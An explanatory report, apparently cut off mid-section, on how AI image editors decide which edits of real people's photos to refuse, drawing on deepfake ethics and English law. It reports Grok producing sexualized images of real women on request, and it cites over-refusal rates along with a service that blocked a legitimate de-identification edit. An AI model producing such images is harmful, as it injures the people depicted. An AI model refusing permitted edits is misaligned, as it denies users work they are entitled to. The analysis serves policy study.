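# Where to draw the line on AI edits of real people's photos: what the evidence on harm supports

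## What an image tool knows when it is asked to edit someone's photo

A user of an AI image tool uploads a photo, types a request such as "replace the background with a beach", and gets back an edited version. Many of these photos show real people, often someone other than the user. Most of the edits are ordinary retouching, but some undress the person, mock them or make them look beaten up, so the companies that run the tools have to choose which requests to decline. It is unsettled whether evidence of harm can guide that choice or whether the companies have only their sense of what looks wrong. The answer depends a good deal on how much information a tool can get before it produces the image.

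### From upload to result

Editing in ChatGPT is fairly typical. The user uploads an image, describes the change in words, and can mark the area to alter with a selection tool. Follow-up requests in the same conversation build on the first result, and OpenAI recommends making revisions this way, one at a time. The user can also supply several images and explain how they relate, for instance by asking for the contents of one picture in the style of another. The same feature could put a dress from a shop's catalogue on a person in a holiday photo.

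The person in an edited photo usually stays recognisable. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found the updated editor much better than its predecessor at preserving people's likeness. This matters because the harm falls on a real person whom someone could recognise from the image or from what accompanies it, such as a caption. The *Image-Based Abuse Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025) from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, counts a nude photo tagged with someone's name as an image of that person, even if the body belongs to somebody else.

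A refusal policy sets out which requests an image tool will decline. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, the company's head of model behavior wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that it was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. A policy with that aim needs some account of which edits do harm.

The tool also needs a place to apply the rules, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes one arrangement. A language model first checks the request against the policy. A separate safety model then checks the text and any input images, including in combination, because a harmless photo and a harmless-sounding sentence can together produce a malicious edit. The safety model also checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

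An image tool must either deliver an edit or decline when the user requests it. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a function, R = S(I, T), in which a system S takes an image I and an instruction T and produces a response R, classed as "allow", "refuse" or "error". In a longer conversation, the instruction includes the earlier turns. The inputs don't include the consent of the person in the photo, their relationship to the user, the user's motive or what the user will do with the picture afterwards.

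### What the request leaves out

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 1,526 conversations in which a user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok produced one. In 57 of them the user wrote as though the photo showed the user, and in the other 1,469 the user referred to someone else. The researchers could read each whole exchange and usually see the pictures, but they still could not establish consent in any case. A user who writes "her" may have the woman's permission, and a user who writes "me" may have uploaded someone else's photo.

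The annotators also sometimes disagreed about plainer facts, such as whether a picture showed a real person or whether the input and the output showed the same one. Two annotators sorted targets by public role (celebrity, politician, content creator, private individual and so on) and reached an agreement score of only 0.441, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An AI model that did the same sorting was right 52% of the time. A tool with web search could do somewhat better by looking up whether a face or a name belongs to a public figure. But a search can't reveal the motive for an edit, and the only person who could report it has an incentive to lie.

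An image tool usually can't detect later sharing either, because the user saves the file and leaves. X is an exception. Grok's replies there are public posts, so it is clear before an image is made that it will be published.

### The criteria

Four criteria recur in arguments about where to draw the line. Sexualization means that an edit makes the person's body or conduct more sexual than it was in the original photo, with or without nudity. Putting a swimsuit on someone photographed in office clothes therefore sexualizes them, while sharpening a beach photo of someone in the same swimsuit does not. Realism is how easily someone could take the result for a real photograph. Targeting covers who the picture shows, that person's relationship to the requester, and whether the requester intends the edit to hurt them. Distribution is whether anyone shares the image, with whom and how widely.

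Consent means the depicted person's agreement to this particular edit, and posting the original photo does not amount to it. Similarly, *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), by the Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, treats agreement to the taking or sharing of a picture as covering only that act. eSafety requires consent to be "express, voluntary and informed". In January 2026, while Grok users were publicly asking for women in transparent bikinis, the Brazilian lawmaker Erika Hilton argued that nobody transfers the right to their own image by accepting a social network's terms of use, according to Chan (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*.

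A fake intimate image is one made or altered to show a real person nude, nearly nude or in a sexual act. Image-based sexual abuse is a broader term for making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. A nudification tool is a service that exists to produce fake nudes from clothed photos. Its owners have little reason to refuse anyone, so choosing a refusal policy is mainly a problem for the makers of general-purpose editors.

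Refusal policies should ban sexual images of children outright. Making or possessing an indecent image of a child is already a crime in England, and in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), a poll from January of that year, 92% of American adults said AI tools should not be allowed to generate sexually explicit content of children. Everything that follows about sexualization concerns adults.

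### Nine test edits

Abstract criteria are easy to agree with until someone applies them. The nine requests below serve as test cases throughout.

| Request | More sexual than the original? | Looks like a real photo? | Who it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the background of a colleague's portrait | No | Yes | An acquaintance |
| Put oneself in a bikini | Yes | Yes | The requester |
| Put a stranger in a bikini | Yes | Yes | A stranger |
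| Make a stranger's dress transparent | Yes | Yes | A stranger |
| Remove an ex-partner's clothes | Yes | Yes | A former partner |
| Draw a sexual cartoon of a politician | Yes | No | A public figure |
| Show a politician, photorealistically, in a clown costume | No | Yes | A public figure |
| Add weight or bruises to a classmate | No | Yes | A peer, perhaps a minor |
| Remove a woman's headscarf | Disputed | Yes | Anyone who wears one |

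Distribution has no column because none of the requests reveals it.

A request to put the user in a bikini and a request to put a stranger in one could involve the same operation on the same kind of photo, and may differ only by a pronoun. Making a dress transparent removes no garment, and the instruction need not contain a sexual word. Fontana and colleagues warn that many small transformations like these look harmless in isolation. The two edits of politicians separate realism from sexualization, since nobody will mistake the cartoon for a photograph and the clown is not sexual. The classmate example shows that an edit can be cruel without being sexual. Adding bruises can also have a legitimate use, such as a film make-up test.

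People do make requests like the headscarf one. Tenbarge reported in *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* that many Grok users had asked it to remove or add a hijab, a sari or a nun's habit.

### Four questions and two errors

Four questions apply to any criterion. Do edits that meet it hurt people more often or more badly than edits that don't? Does it separate abusive edits from harmless ones? Can a tool tell at request time whether an edit meets it? Which legitimate uses would it rule out?

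A rule can track harm without separating harmful edits from harmless ones. Suppose a tool refused to edit any photo of a woman. The rule would track abuse, at least on X, where 80.9% of the people in the sexualized images that Fontana and colleagues studied were feminine-presenting. A tool could also apply it, since the researchers' AI model judged gender presentation correctly in 99.5% of the cases they checked. But almost all edits of women's photos are presumably harmless, so the rule would block a new background for a female colleague's portrait, a woman's picture of herself in a bikini, and nearly everything else women want from the tool.

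Consent, by contrast, would distinguish the two bikini edits better than any other available criterion, but the tool has no way to check it. Consent can still be useful because policies combine criteria, and a weak signal may add something to a strong one. If the user asks for nudity and mentions that the photo shows an ex, the two facts together are more informative than either alone.

A refusal policy can fail by declining a harmless edit (a wrongful refusal) or by carrying out an abusive one (missed abuse). Yang and colleagues measured something close to both. They took 660 images, half safe and half unsafe, across 11 categories of risk such as violence, hate and sexual content, and paired each image with nine fixed instructions. Three of the instructions were neutral ("improve the image quality"), three asked the tool to obscure or anonymize sensitive content, and three asked it to amplify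 or spread harmful content. One of Google's Gemini models refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions and 14.0% of the benign ones. A small OpenAI model refused 81.6% and 11.5%. The local version of Alibaba's Qwen editor, which had no service-side filter, never refused, so it made no wrongful refusals but carried out every abusive request.

Suppose 30 of every 1,000 edit requests are abusive, about the share Fontana and colleagues found among Grok's image conversations. A tool with Gemini's error rates would stop 26 of the 30 and miss 4. At Gemini's 14% rate of wrongful blocking, it would also refuse about 136 of the 970 harmless requests, so more than four in five refusals would be mistakes. The benchmark exaggerates this problem because its "safe" images were on themes close to risky ones. On ordinary photos, Gemini's rate of wrongful blocking fell to 3.6%, or about 35 requests in the same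 thousand, which is still more than the 26 it would rightly stop. The exact figures are unreliable because the inputs come from different systems and Grok's share counts only requests that succeeded. But when abuse is a small fraction of traffic, even a modest error rate on harmless edits means that most refusals are mistakes.

A rule that presumably exists to protect famous people can wrongly block an edit that would make one of them harder to recognise. *VisualErase* (2026) reports an attempt to alter Taylor Swift's face in a photo so that it no longer identified her. A commercial GPT-based service blocked the finished image. The researchers reworded the request to say that they wanted to de-identify the face, and the service blocked that too, under a rule about public figures.

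The person in the photo is also the one harmed by missed abuse, despite having no part in the exchange, while a wrongful refusal affects the user, who can often go to another tool. That is a good reason to weigh missed abuse more heavily. How much more heavily depends on the evidence of how much harm each kind of edit does.

### Where intuition gives out

People have quick reactions to most of the nine edits, and sometimes they agree. YouGov asked 1,133 American adults whether AI tools should be allowed to make "undressed" images of real adults, meaning underwear, lingerie or bikinis without nudity. Eighty per cent said no and 9% said yes. In Britain, YouGov found 87% against and 5% in favour. These results suggest broad opposition to putting a stranger in a bikini, but a rule that followed them literally would also stop a woman from seeing herself in one, because she is a real adult too.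 Most respondents probably had strangers in mind, given that the polls came out during the row over Grok. The American poll also found 63% against realistic images of public figures and 18% in favour, but a ban on such images would cover a flattering campaign portrait as well as the politician in the clown costume.

People who agree about editing a stranger into a bikini disagree about removing a woman's headscarf. Both edits uncover something the woman in the photo had covered. For a woman who never shows her hair in public, removing the headscarf may be the worse of the two. Someone who has never worn one may hardly see it as undressing.

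Official bodies have split in the same way. eSafety treats an image as intimate if it shows a person without religious or cultural attire that they consistently wear in public, such as a Muslim woman's niqab or a Sikh man's turban, provided that they could reasonably expect privacy. The Law Commission accepted that sharing such an image can cause serious harm but left it out of its proposed offences, mostly for reasons of workability. It thought the definition would become subjective and uncertain, a special rule for religious belief would be inconsistent, and it would be hard to prove in court that the person who shared the image knew what it meant to the person in it.

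The Law Commission concedes the harm, so the dispute is partly about what can be proved in court. A man who forwards a snapshot of a bareheaded woman may not know that she normally covers her hair. But a user who asks an image tool to remove a woman's headscarf has seen it, and the photo the tool receives shows it too. The photo and the request will not show whether she wears it every day or wore it once to visit a mosque, or whether she is the one asking.

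## Philosophical accounts of why an edit wrongs the person shown

Philosophers distinguish harming someone, which leaves them worse off, from wronging them, which violates a claim they have on others. If a landlord secretly films a tenant, never gets caught and never shows anyone the footage, the landlord has wronged the tenant, perhaps without harming them. Several accounts of what is bad about fake images rely on this kind of wrong. If they are right, a lack of evidence of harm would not make an edit acceptable.

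Most of this work is about pornographic deepfakes. A deepfake is a realistic fake video, picture or recording of a real person, and the first well-known ones used machine learning to put famous actresses' faces on porn performers' bodies. Editing a photo of an ex-partner to make them look naked is similar. The sexual cartoon of a politician and the photorealistic clown are less similar, so they help show what each account depends on.

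### The pervert's dilemma

People tend to condemn pornographic deepfakes on reflex, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2020) observed in a post on the philosopher Carl Öhman, who asked whether anyone could justify the reaction. In Öhman's example, A posts a video online, and B feeds it to a program that puts A's face on an actor in a pornographic film, knowing that A would object. The technology guarantees that A will never find out and that nobody can pass the film on. Öhman thinks most people would still say that B did something wrong, while admitting to having no data on this. Yet few people object if B merely has a vivid sexual fantasy about A, and some survey respondents draw the same comparison themselves. Three claims now conflict:

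1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally fine.
3. If the person can never find out and nobody can share the result, no morally relevant difference separates the deepfake from the fantasy.

The intuition that a deepfake is worse than a fantasy doesn't seem to depend on the deepfake taking more effort and so showing worse intent. Some fantasies take effort too, and people would hardly feel better about a deepfake that took one click. Nor does it seem to depend on the risk that a file, unlike a thought, can leak, because the deepfake still seems worse under Öhman's two guarantees, which rule out leaks.

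Öhman's own solution is to ask how much context a moral judgement should consider. Judged in isolation, B's film is as permissible as the fantasy. But men make and watch most deepfakes, women appear in them, and the practice as a whole helps reduce women to sexual objects, though no single film is responsible. Öhman argues that fantasy is different because it isn't a gendered practice in the way deepfakes are. The support for this is thin, consisting of one study in which men reported thinking about sex about 19 times a day and women 10, a gap no larger than the one for thoughts about food or sleep. Öhman concedes that the comparison still needs statistical confirmation.

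On this view, undressing an ex-partner and never sharing the picture is no worse than imagining it, if one looks only at that user. But a company that decides whether its editor will undress people decides for every user at once, and Öhman finds the wrong at that level. Whether the politician cartoon is wrong depends on the politician. Öhman thinks a pornographic deepfake of the actress Jennifer Lawrence is worse than one of George W. Bush, because mockery of rich, powerful men isn't a social problem. The view gives no reason to object to the clown edit.

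### Consent to the making of an image

Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, objects that Öhman's argument about group harm, even if sound, does not explain the grievance of the person shown. An ex-partner who discovered the picture would presumably complain about what the user did to them, and would not need to mention women as a group. The argument would also leave a man with little to complain about if his ex-girlfriend edited his photo to show him naked.

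Benn starts from ordinary pornography. Agreeing to sex does not mean agreeing to be recorded, so someone who hides a camera in an Airbnb wrongs a couple who are happily having sex there. A sexual image therefore needs separate consent from whoever it is of. An image can be of someone because people can recognise them in it, or because it derives physically from light that bounced off them, so a blurred photo of someone's feet is still a photo of them. Both connections can survive editing. A pornographic photo still needs consent after someone adds a cartoon filter, although at some point the link breaks, for instance if only one pixel of the original remains.

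The argument also covers innocent photos that become pornography through editing or context, as when someone posts a holiday picture in a bikini on a hard-core site. Benn borrows a definition on which material is pornography if one can reasonably expect most of its intended audience to treat it that way. So undressing the ex-partner is wrong as soon as the image is made, even if nobody else ever sees it. The cartoon is wrong if its maker expects people to use it as pornography, and probably not if the only plausible response is laughter. Benn suggests that some non-sexual uses, such as advertisements and fake political speeches, may also need consent, but does not say which, so the clown case remains open.

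It is less clear whether this resolves the dilemma. A fantasy uses no photograph, but Benn thinks that wholly synthetic pornography, which also uses none, can be objectionable if the maker means someone to be identifiable, and a fantasy about an ex is about an identifiable person too. The remaining difference is that one is a picture and the other isn't, and Öhman had already asked why that should matter. A related paper, *Deepfakes at face value*, answers that people have a legitimate interest in authority over the uses of their own image, which a deepfake can subvert without causing any harm. That explains why a picture is different if the authority extends to pictures nobody sees.

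### Control over how one appears

*The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) also gives weight to consent but makes a narrower claim. De Ruiter proposes a right to digital self-representation, under which others may not manipulate data about a person's face or voice to produce hyper-realistic footage that shows them in ways they would object to. The right rests partly on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. Since that principle would cover almost any disregard for someone's wishes, de Ruiter adds Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people *are* their bodies and don't merely have them. Other people know us by our faces, so a convincing fake interferes with who we are to them. Kate, who was targeted with a deepfake, told a journalist that an edited still can be obviously unreal, but that seeing "your own face reacting and moving" brought panic.

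De Ruiter holds that a pornographic deepfake would wrong the person shown even if nobody else saw it. In the case of the undiscovered picture of the ex-partner, the ex doesn't see it either. The Kantian part of the argument still applies, because the user has overridden the ex's will. The part about identity gives much less support, because nobody's view of the ex has changed, including the ex's own. De Ruiter also allows, in a parenthesis, that people may only mind how they appear in footage that others see. So the edit is probably still wrong on this account, but mainly for the Kantian reason.

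Read literally, the right doesn't cover the sexual cartoon of a politician, because it isn't realistic, but it does cover the clown image if the politician would object, as most candidates for office would. Most politicians would probably want the reverse. De Ruiter leaves room for humour that harms nobody and denies that people may fully control how others depict them, but doesn't say how to square this with a test based on what the person would object to.

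Applying the test also involves guessing. BOOM's *Why deepfake porn harms victims even though it's not really them* gives the example of Neera, who makes deepfake pornography of Julian on the mistaken assumption that he won't mind because it isn't a true depiction of him. An image tool would have less information about the person shown than Neera has about Julian.

Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins (2023) argue instead that the wrong lies in distribution. In their view, people's interest in managing their own relationships gives them a right that others not tamper with their social identity. Someone who knowingly spreads a false depiction of a person violates that right, unless a weightier reason justifies doing so. Realism makes the violation worse because a vivid fake is hard to doubt, even for viewers who have reason to.

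Tampering, however, requires an intention to change how others see the person, and someone who makes a fake for private use may not have one. Story and Jenkins therefore call private creation worrying, because the maker may start treating the person differently, but perhaps not wrong in itself. This is the most lenient verdict on the undressed ex-partner. The cartoon would do little to a politician's social identity, since nobody takes it as a record of anything. A shared clown picture would count as tampering only if it mattered socially. Story and Jenkins regard a video that puts Jim Carrey's face on Spider-Man as harmless because it does not matter in that way. A clown costume is usually harmless too, unless the picture seemed to show the politician wearing it at a funeral.

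### Fakes that nobody believes

A fake can harm the person it shows even if it fools nobody. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, illustrate this with a legend, almost certainly untrue, about Lyndon Johnson. Johnson supposedly told an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. The aide protested that nobody would believe it, and Johnson replied that the point was to make the man deny it. A deepfake of the same scene would likewise leave the politician denying it on live television. Rini and Cohen call this illocutionary harm, meaning that someone forces a person to talk about something they had every right not to discuss.

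A fake can wrong someone even when what it shows is true. In 2001 a tabloid published photos of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. Respectable outlets did not pursue the story, and she could avoid the subject for several years. A fake video of her coming out would have forced her to either confirm her sexuality or lie about it.

Rini and Cohen describe two further harms. Virtual domination occurs when users request sex scenes with a particular woman and thereby turn her into something that does whatever they want. Panoptic gaslighting, the most speculative harm, is the use of many small fakes to make someone distrust their own memory. It has some experimental support. Rini and Cohen cite studies in which people who saw doctored photos of themselves with broken pencils became more likely to remember breaking them, and people who saw a fake video of themselves cheating at a gambling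 game signed confessions.

Virtual domination needs no audience, so it covers an edit that undresses an ex-partner even if the ex never learns of the picture. The other harms don't arise in that case. Ordinarily, neither politician has much to deny. But Rini and Cohen concede that rumours and cruder fakes can already force denials, so a cartoon that hints at an affair might force one too, as might a clown edit of a photo from a memorial service. Realism adds to the pressure to deny but isn't strictly necessary.

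Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, goes further and calls realism "secondary". Mahr argues that "visual coercion" matters more, meaning the use of images to impose a sexual role on someone, nearly always a woman, and thereby humiliate or silence her. The main example is the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, who was targeted with a fabricated pornographic video in 2018 in retaliation for her outspokenness. Few people thought it was real, but she still received a flood of sexual abuse and rape threats. Fisher (2026), in *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, makes a similar point about the women whose photos Grok altered, many of whom were severely distressed by pictures known to be fake.

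A sexual cartoon of a female politician is therefore a central case for Mahr, who sees sexual shaming as an old way of telling women that they don't belong in public life. The same cartoon of a man would matter much less on this account, and the clown falls outside it because it isn't sexual. The private picture of the ex-partner is harder to judge. Mahr objects to creating sexual images without consent as well as to circulating them, but describes the harm as imposed "sexualized visibility", and a picture that nobody sees doesn't make the person visible. Ayyub's case can't help here, because she was hurt by the response of thousands of strangers.

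### What follows for each criterion

| Account | Must the edit be sexual? | Must it look real? | Must someone share it? | Does it matter who it shows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Öhman | Yes | No | No, if it belongs to a harmful practice | Yes, mainly whether it is a woman |
| Benn | Mostly | No | No | No, apart from children, who can't consent |
| de Ruiter | No | Yes | Probably not | Only whether they would object |
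| Rini and Cohen | Only for virtual domination | No, but it adds pressure | Only for forced denials | Public figures face more forced denials |
| Story and Jenkins | No, but it must matter socially | No, but it makes things worse | Yes | No |
| Mahr | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes, mainly whether it is a woman |

People disagree about realism partly because they have different victims in mind. Kate was upset because the video was so believable, while Ayyub suffered even though few people believed hers. Both sides can be right if realism makes the injury worse but is not necessary for it. In that case, the cartoon is a milder version of the photorealistic fake, and a rule that exempted every obviously unreal image would allow some abuse.

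The disagreement over sharing matters less in practice, because no image tool can offer Öhman's guarantees. The user gets an ordinary file, which a new partner may find on the user's phone or the user may send to a group chat after a quarrel. Story and Jenkins note that perfectly secure private use is possible but rare. So even someone who thinks a truly private fake wrongs nobody has a reason to want the tool to refuse, and that reason is stronger the more often such images reach other people.

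Treating sexual edits as a special category is harder to justify than it looks. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that people who accept online sex work can't consistently judge pornographic deepfakes worse than other deepfakes. If sexual content is fine whenever the performer consents, the fake seems wrong because the person shown didn't consent, and a person edited into a clown didn't consent either. Benn partly answers this by arguing that consent works differently in sex. A proxy may consent to surgery for an unconscious patient, but nobody may consent to sex or pornography on their behalf. This shows that people treat sex as special, but not why they should. Evidence that sexual edits hurt people more than other edits would answer Räsänen better than another intuition.

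### The case for leaving private images alone

Someone who draws an ex-partner naked in a sketchbook has made a sexual picture without consent, and many people would find that creepy but not want anyone to stop it. Öhman considers a man who draws realistic pornographic pictures of women he saw that day and then destroys them. For Öhman, whether this is wrong depends on whether such drawing plays a part in women's oppression, which Öhman doubts it currently does. Benn stresses that no sharp line separates unedited photos from edited ones, since Victorian studios were already removing freckles and slimming waists. There is also no sharp line between edited photos and drawings, so someone who denies that private edits wrong the person shown can argue that if the sketch is tolerable, so is the edit.

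The free-expression argument starts from the same point. The Centre for Free Expression's *Indicting Deepfakes* (2023) warns against treating deepfake pornography purely as sexual violence and ignoring its role as fantasy. It raises the concern that the law will increasingly punish people for exploring fantasies online, as if that were abuse or a step towards it, and that the burden will fall on sexual minorities and on racialized and marginalized men. This is a serious objection to criminal offences for private creation, which English law now includes. It is a weaker objection to an AI tool refusing such requests, because the user faces no police investigation and can still draw by hand.

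Refusing an edit is a greater loss when the edit is satire. The European Court of Human Rights treats distortion and provocation as inherent to satire, and its protection of satire can cover sexual depictions of politicians. Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, treats intimate fakes as a privacy wrong for which victims should be able to sue, and parody as a test of how far liability should go. Benn denies that a fake intrudes on anyone's private affairs, since it reveals nothing about them. If Benn is right, privacy can't set the limit of satire, and we have to consider the picture's purpose instead.

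The most general worry is that anyone can claim an offence to dignity. Benn considers it a strength that the argument does not "stand or fall" with empirical research on harm, but this also means that evidence can neither support nor refute such a claim. A politician shown in a clown costume can claim an insult to dignity as easily as a woman shown in a fake nude, so without some further limit the rule would protect whoever objects most readily.

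The best reply to the view that a wrong requires evidence of harm is the example of a camera hidden in an Airbnb. Nearly everyone thinks the camera wrongs the couple it films, even if they never find out, and nobody needs a study to reach that judgment. But the camera records something real about the couple, whereas a fake nude is invented. If the camera is wrong because it intrudes, the example does not carry over to fake nudes. It does carry over if the lack of consent is enough to make the camera wrong, but then many other things done without consent would be wrong too.

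### Which claims evidence could test

Several premises in these arguments are predictions about people. Öhman's example depends on most people condemning an undiscoverable private fake. Researchers can test this with a vignette experiment that describes the same picture, varies whether the maker shares it, and compares the judgements. De Ruiter's emphasis on realism suggests that victims of convincing fakes suffer more than victims of crude ones. If realism matters as little as Mahr thinks, the gap should be small, and the threat of fakes should drive women out of public life whether or not anyone believes the fakes. Story and Jenkins assume that memories of seeing something, like beliefs, persist after a person learns it was false, but they found no study that had tested this for images. They also worry that private fakes change how makers treat the people in them, which researchers could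 in principle test by asking the makers.

Surveys of victims can't show whether the ex-partner is wronged by a picture that stays hidden forever, because nobody can ask a person how they feel about an image they don't know exists. Researchers can ask people how they would feel if they found out, but that measures the effect of finding out.

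## English law on making and sharing fake intimate images

In 2022 the Law Commission advised against punishing people who only make a fake intimate image. But since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to make one without consent, even if nobody else sees it. Parliament also had to define nudity, realism and consent precisely enough for courts to apply them, so the statutes are an attempt to turn the criteria into rules.

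### What counts as intimate

When the Law Commission reviewed the law, sharing a private sexual image in order to cause distress was a crime, but the offence excluded images that someone had altered to make them sexual. A man who posted a convincing fake nude of his ex-wife to upset her could not be guilty of that offence.

The Commission proposed a single definition of an intimate image, covering any image that was sexual, nude or partly nude, or that showed someone using the toilet. Partial nudity included genitals, buttocks or breasts covered only by underwear, and any picture that left the person similarly exposed. For sharing, an altered photo, such as one made with a nudification app, would count if it appeared to be an intimate image of the victim, even if the victim had never undressed.

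The Commission's definition left out things people ordinarily see on a public street, such as kissing or a man's bare chest. It also left out photos of a woman without her usual headscarf, pictures that reveal someone's sexuality, and ordinary photos with semen on them. The Commission accepted that all of these could be harmful, but it excluded them because of concerns about clear drafting and about what the picture itself shows, so harm alone was not enough to make an image intimate.

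### Consent instead of motive

The older offences required prosecutors to prove a motive, either sexual gratification or an intention to distress or humiliate the victim. The Commission objected that people also share intimate images as a joke, for money, for status or for no clear reason, and that the victim suffers regardless. A defendant could admit to sharing the picture and go free because prosecutors could not prove why. 5KBW, a barristers' chambers, notes that lawyers considered the need to prove intent an important factor in low prosecution rates, though this is a professional impression rather than a measured effect.

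The Commission therefore recommended a basic offence of taking or sharing an intimate image without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent. Over 300 of the people and organisations it consulted supported this. It also recommended more serious offences, with longer sentences, for people who act for sexual gratification or to humiliate. McGlynn and Rackley (2021), two law professors, had argued in a briefing to the Commission that grading offences by motive would create a needless hierarchy among victims. The End Violence Against Women Coalition also argued, in *Law Commission reforms would strengthen protections for women and girls online* (2022), that the test should be consent, not the perpetrator's motivation.

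The Commission justified the longer sentences by how much the offender is to blame, and agreed that the harm to the victim is not directly related to the motive. If that is right, a refusal policy that looked only for malice would miss a user who makes a fake nude of a colleague for a laugh. But the Commission relied on what consultees told it and did not compare the harm done by people with different motives.

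It also decided that prosecutors should not have to prove harm, since this would be hard on victims and would obstruct prosecutions.

### The sharing offences

Parliament adopted most of this scheme for sharing in the Online Safety Act 2023, which added sections 66B to 66D to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. They took effect on 31 January 2024. The basic offence carries up to six months in prison. Sharing an image to alarm, distress or humiliate someone, or for sexual gratification, carries up to two years, as does threatening to share one. Threatening to share a fake nude can be an offence even if the image does not exist.

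Sharing means giving or showing the image to another person, or making it available to them, so showing it to one friend on a phone counts.

The Act exempts some photos taken in public places, but only if the person pictured was voluntarily in the intimate state shown, or whoever shared the photo reasonably believed so. The exemption therefore does not cover a street photo of a stranger edited to make them look undressed. Another exemption covers intimate images that have already been public with the person's consent. It applies to the intimate image itself, so it does not cover a nude version of a clothed photo that the person posted on Instagram.

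The rules differ elsewhere in the United Kingdom. According to *The Law and Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Images (‘Deepfakes’)*, a guide by the online safety charity SWGfL, Scotland punishes sharing a fake if the person sharing it intends to cause fear, alarm or distress, or is reckless about causing it. Northern Ireland has no law on sharing fakes. Neither has an offence of making them, though both are considering one.

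### Whether making an image should be a crime

The Law Commission advised against an offence of making fake intimate images because it had heard that most of the harm came from sharing them or threatening to. It knew that nudification tools were popular when it gave this advice, and its summary mentions one website that received 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021.

Allen (2022) gives more of the Commission's reasoning in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse*. The Commission thought that a victim who never learns of a fake suffers little or no harm, and it weighed this against the maker's freedom of expression. It considered secretly taking a real photo, for example with a hidden camera in an Airbnb, a more tangible violation of privacy, whether or not the victim knows.

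Allen finds this inconsistent. He argues that if prosecutors need not prove harm, the wrong must lie in the act itself, so a lack of harm is no reason to let people make fakes. But speeding is an offence because it tends to get people hurt, and prosecutors don't have to show that a particular driver hurt anyone. The Commission could likewise ask whether making fakes usually does serious harm before recommending an offence, without requiring proof of harm at every trial. Allen's point about leaks is harder to answer, since whoever makes the file is responsible for the risk that it gets out.

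In April 2024 the government proposed an offence of creating fakes, but only where the maker intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation or acted for sexual gratification. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) argued in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* that the offence should depend only on consent. They wrote that motives are hard to prove and make no difference to what victims experience. They also expected defendants to say they were joking, and pointed out that the nudification service ClothOff already advertised how much people enjoyed the joke.

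They argue for punishing creation mainly by comparing it with voyeurism, since most jurisdictions punish secret recording whether or not anyone shares the result. They add that many victims experience the making of a fake as something like an assault, and the file as a threat. They reject the objection that a fake is only a sexual fantasy, arguing that a fake, unlike a fantasy or even a drawing, is a digital file that someone can share deliberately or by accident.

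The evidence offered on deterrence is modest. In a survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American campaign group, most people who admitted image-based abuse said criminal penalties would have been the most effective way to stop them. They were guessing about their own past behaviour, and the question was not specifically about making fakes. More concretely, the largest deepfake pornography website and a nudification app blocked British visitors after the government announced its proposal. This made fakes harder to get, but nobody knows how many people gave up.

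Critics say that police cannot enforce such a law against something done in private. McGlynn and Toparlak accept that police will get involved only once a fake comes to light, but argue that the offence still has value as a statement that the conduct is wrong. This limit on enforcement makes the offence a weak way to prevent hidden fakes, but it also reduces the danger to people who keep a fantasy to themselves, which was the Centre for Free Expression's concern. Over-criminalising teenagers is a more serious risk, because a fake of a classmate is quite likely to come to light. McGlynn and Toparlak answer that most jurisdictions have guidance limiting prosecutions of young people.

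### The offence of creating a fake

Parliament made consent the test for creating fake intimate images of adults. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added sections 66E to 66H to the Sexual Offences Act, which cover creating these images and requesting their creation. Under section 66E, it is an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another person without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The prosecution does not have to prove a motive or that the image was shared. The maximum sentence is the same short term as for the basic offence of sharing an intimate image.

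The image must appear to show an adult, because separate and stricter law covers children. It must also appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person. This second requirement concerns only how the image looks, so a photorealistic nude of a politician riding a dragon meets it even if nobody would believe the scene. So would a fake like the one of Rana Ayyub, even if every viewer knew it was false. An ordinary drawing does not meet it, however cruel or explicit. A photographic face pasted onto a drawn naked body is harder to classify, but the words "or to include" suggest that it may count.

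Finally, the image must appear to show the person in an "intimate state". Section 66D(5) lists these states:

- taking part in a sexual act, or doing something else that a reasonable person would consider sexual
- having all or part of the genitals, buttocks or breasts exposed
- urinating, defecating or carrying out related personal care.

Section 66D(6) widens the meaning of "exposed" to include body parts visible through wet or transparent clothing, and parts covered only by underwear. It also includes parts hidden by something other than clothing, if the hidden area is no bigger than underwear would typically cover. Putting an emoji over each nipple therefore makes no difference. McGlynn and Toparlak had criticised the government's 2024 proposal for allowing this. Section 66D(8) excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", apart from breastfeeding.

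Under section 66E(4), a user who modifies a photo does not commit the offence if the edit adds no new person and no intimate state that was missing from the original. Brightening an ex-partner's real nude selfie is therefore not creating a fake, though sharing it would still be an offence. Adding another naked person to the selfie would be creating a fake. The provision compares the image before and after the edit, and an image tool has both versions.

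The wording of section 66D is a little awkward for a photo that already shows someone in underwear. It treats breasts in a bra as exposed, so a defendant who edited out the bra could argue that the original photo already showed exposed breasts. A court would probably answer that the edit shows a part of the body the photo did not.

### Consent, requests and excuses

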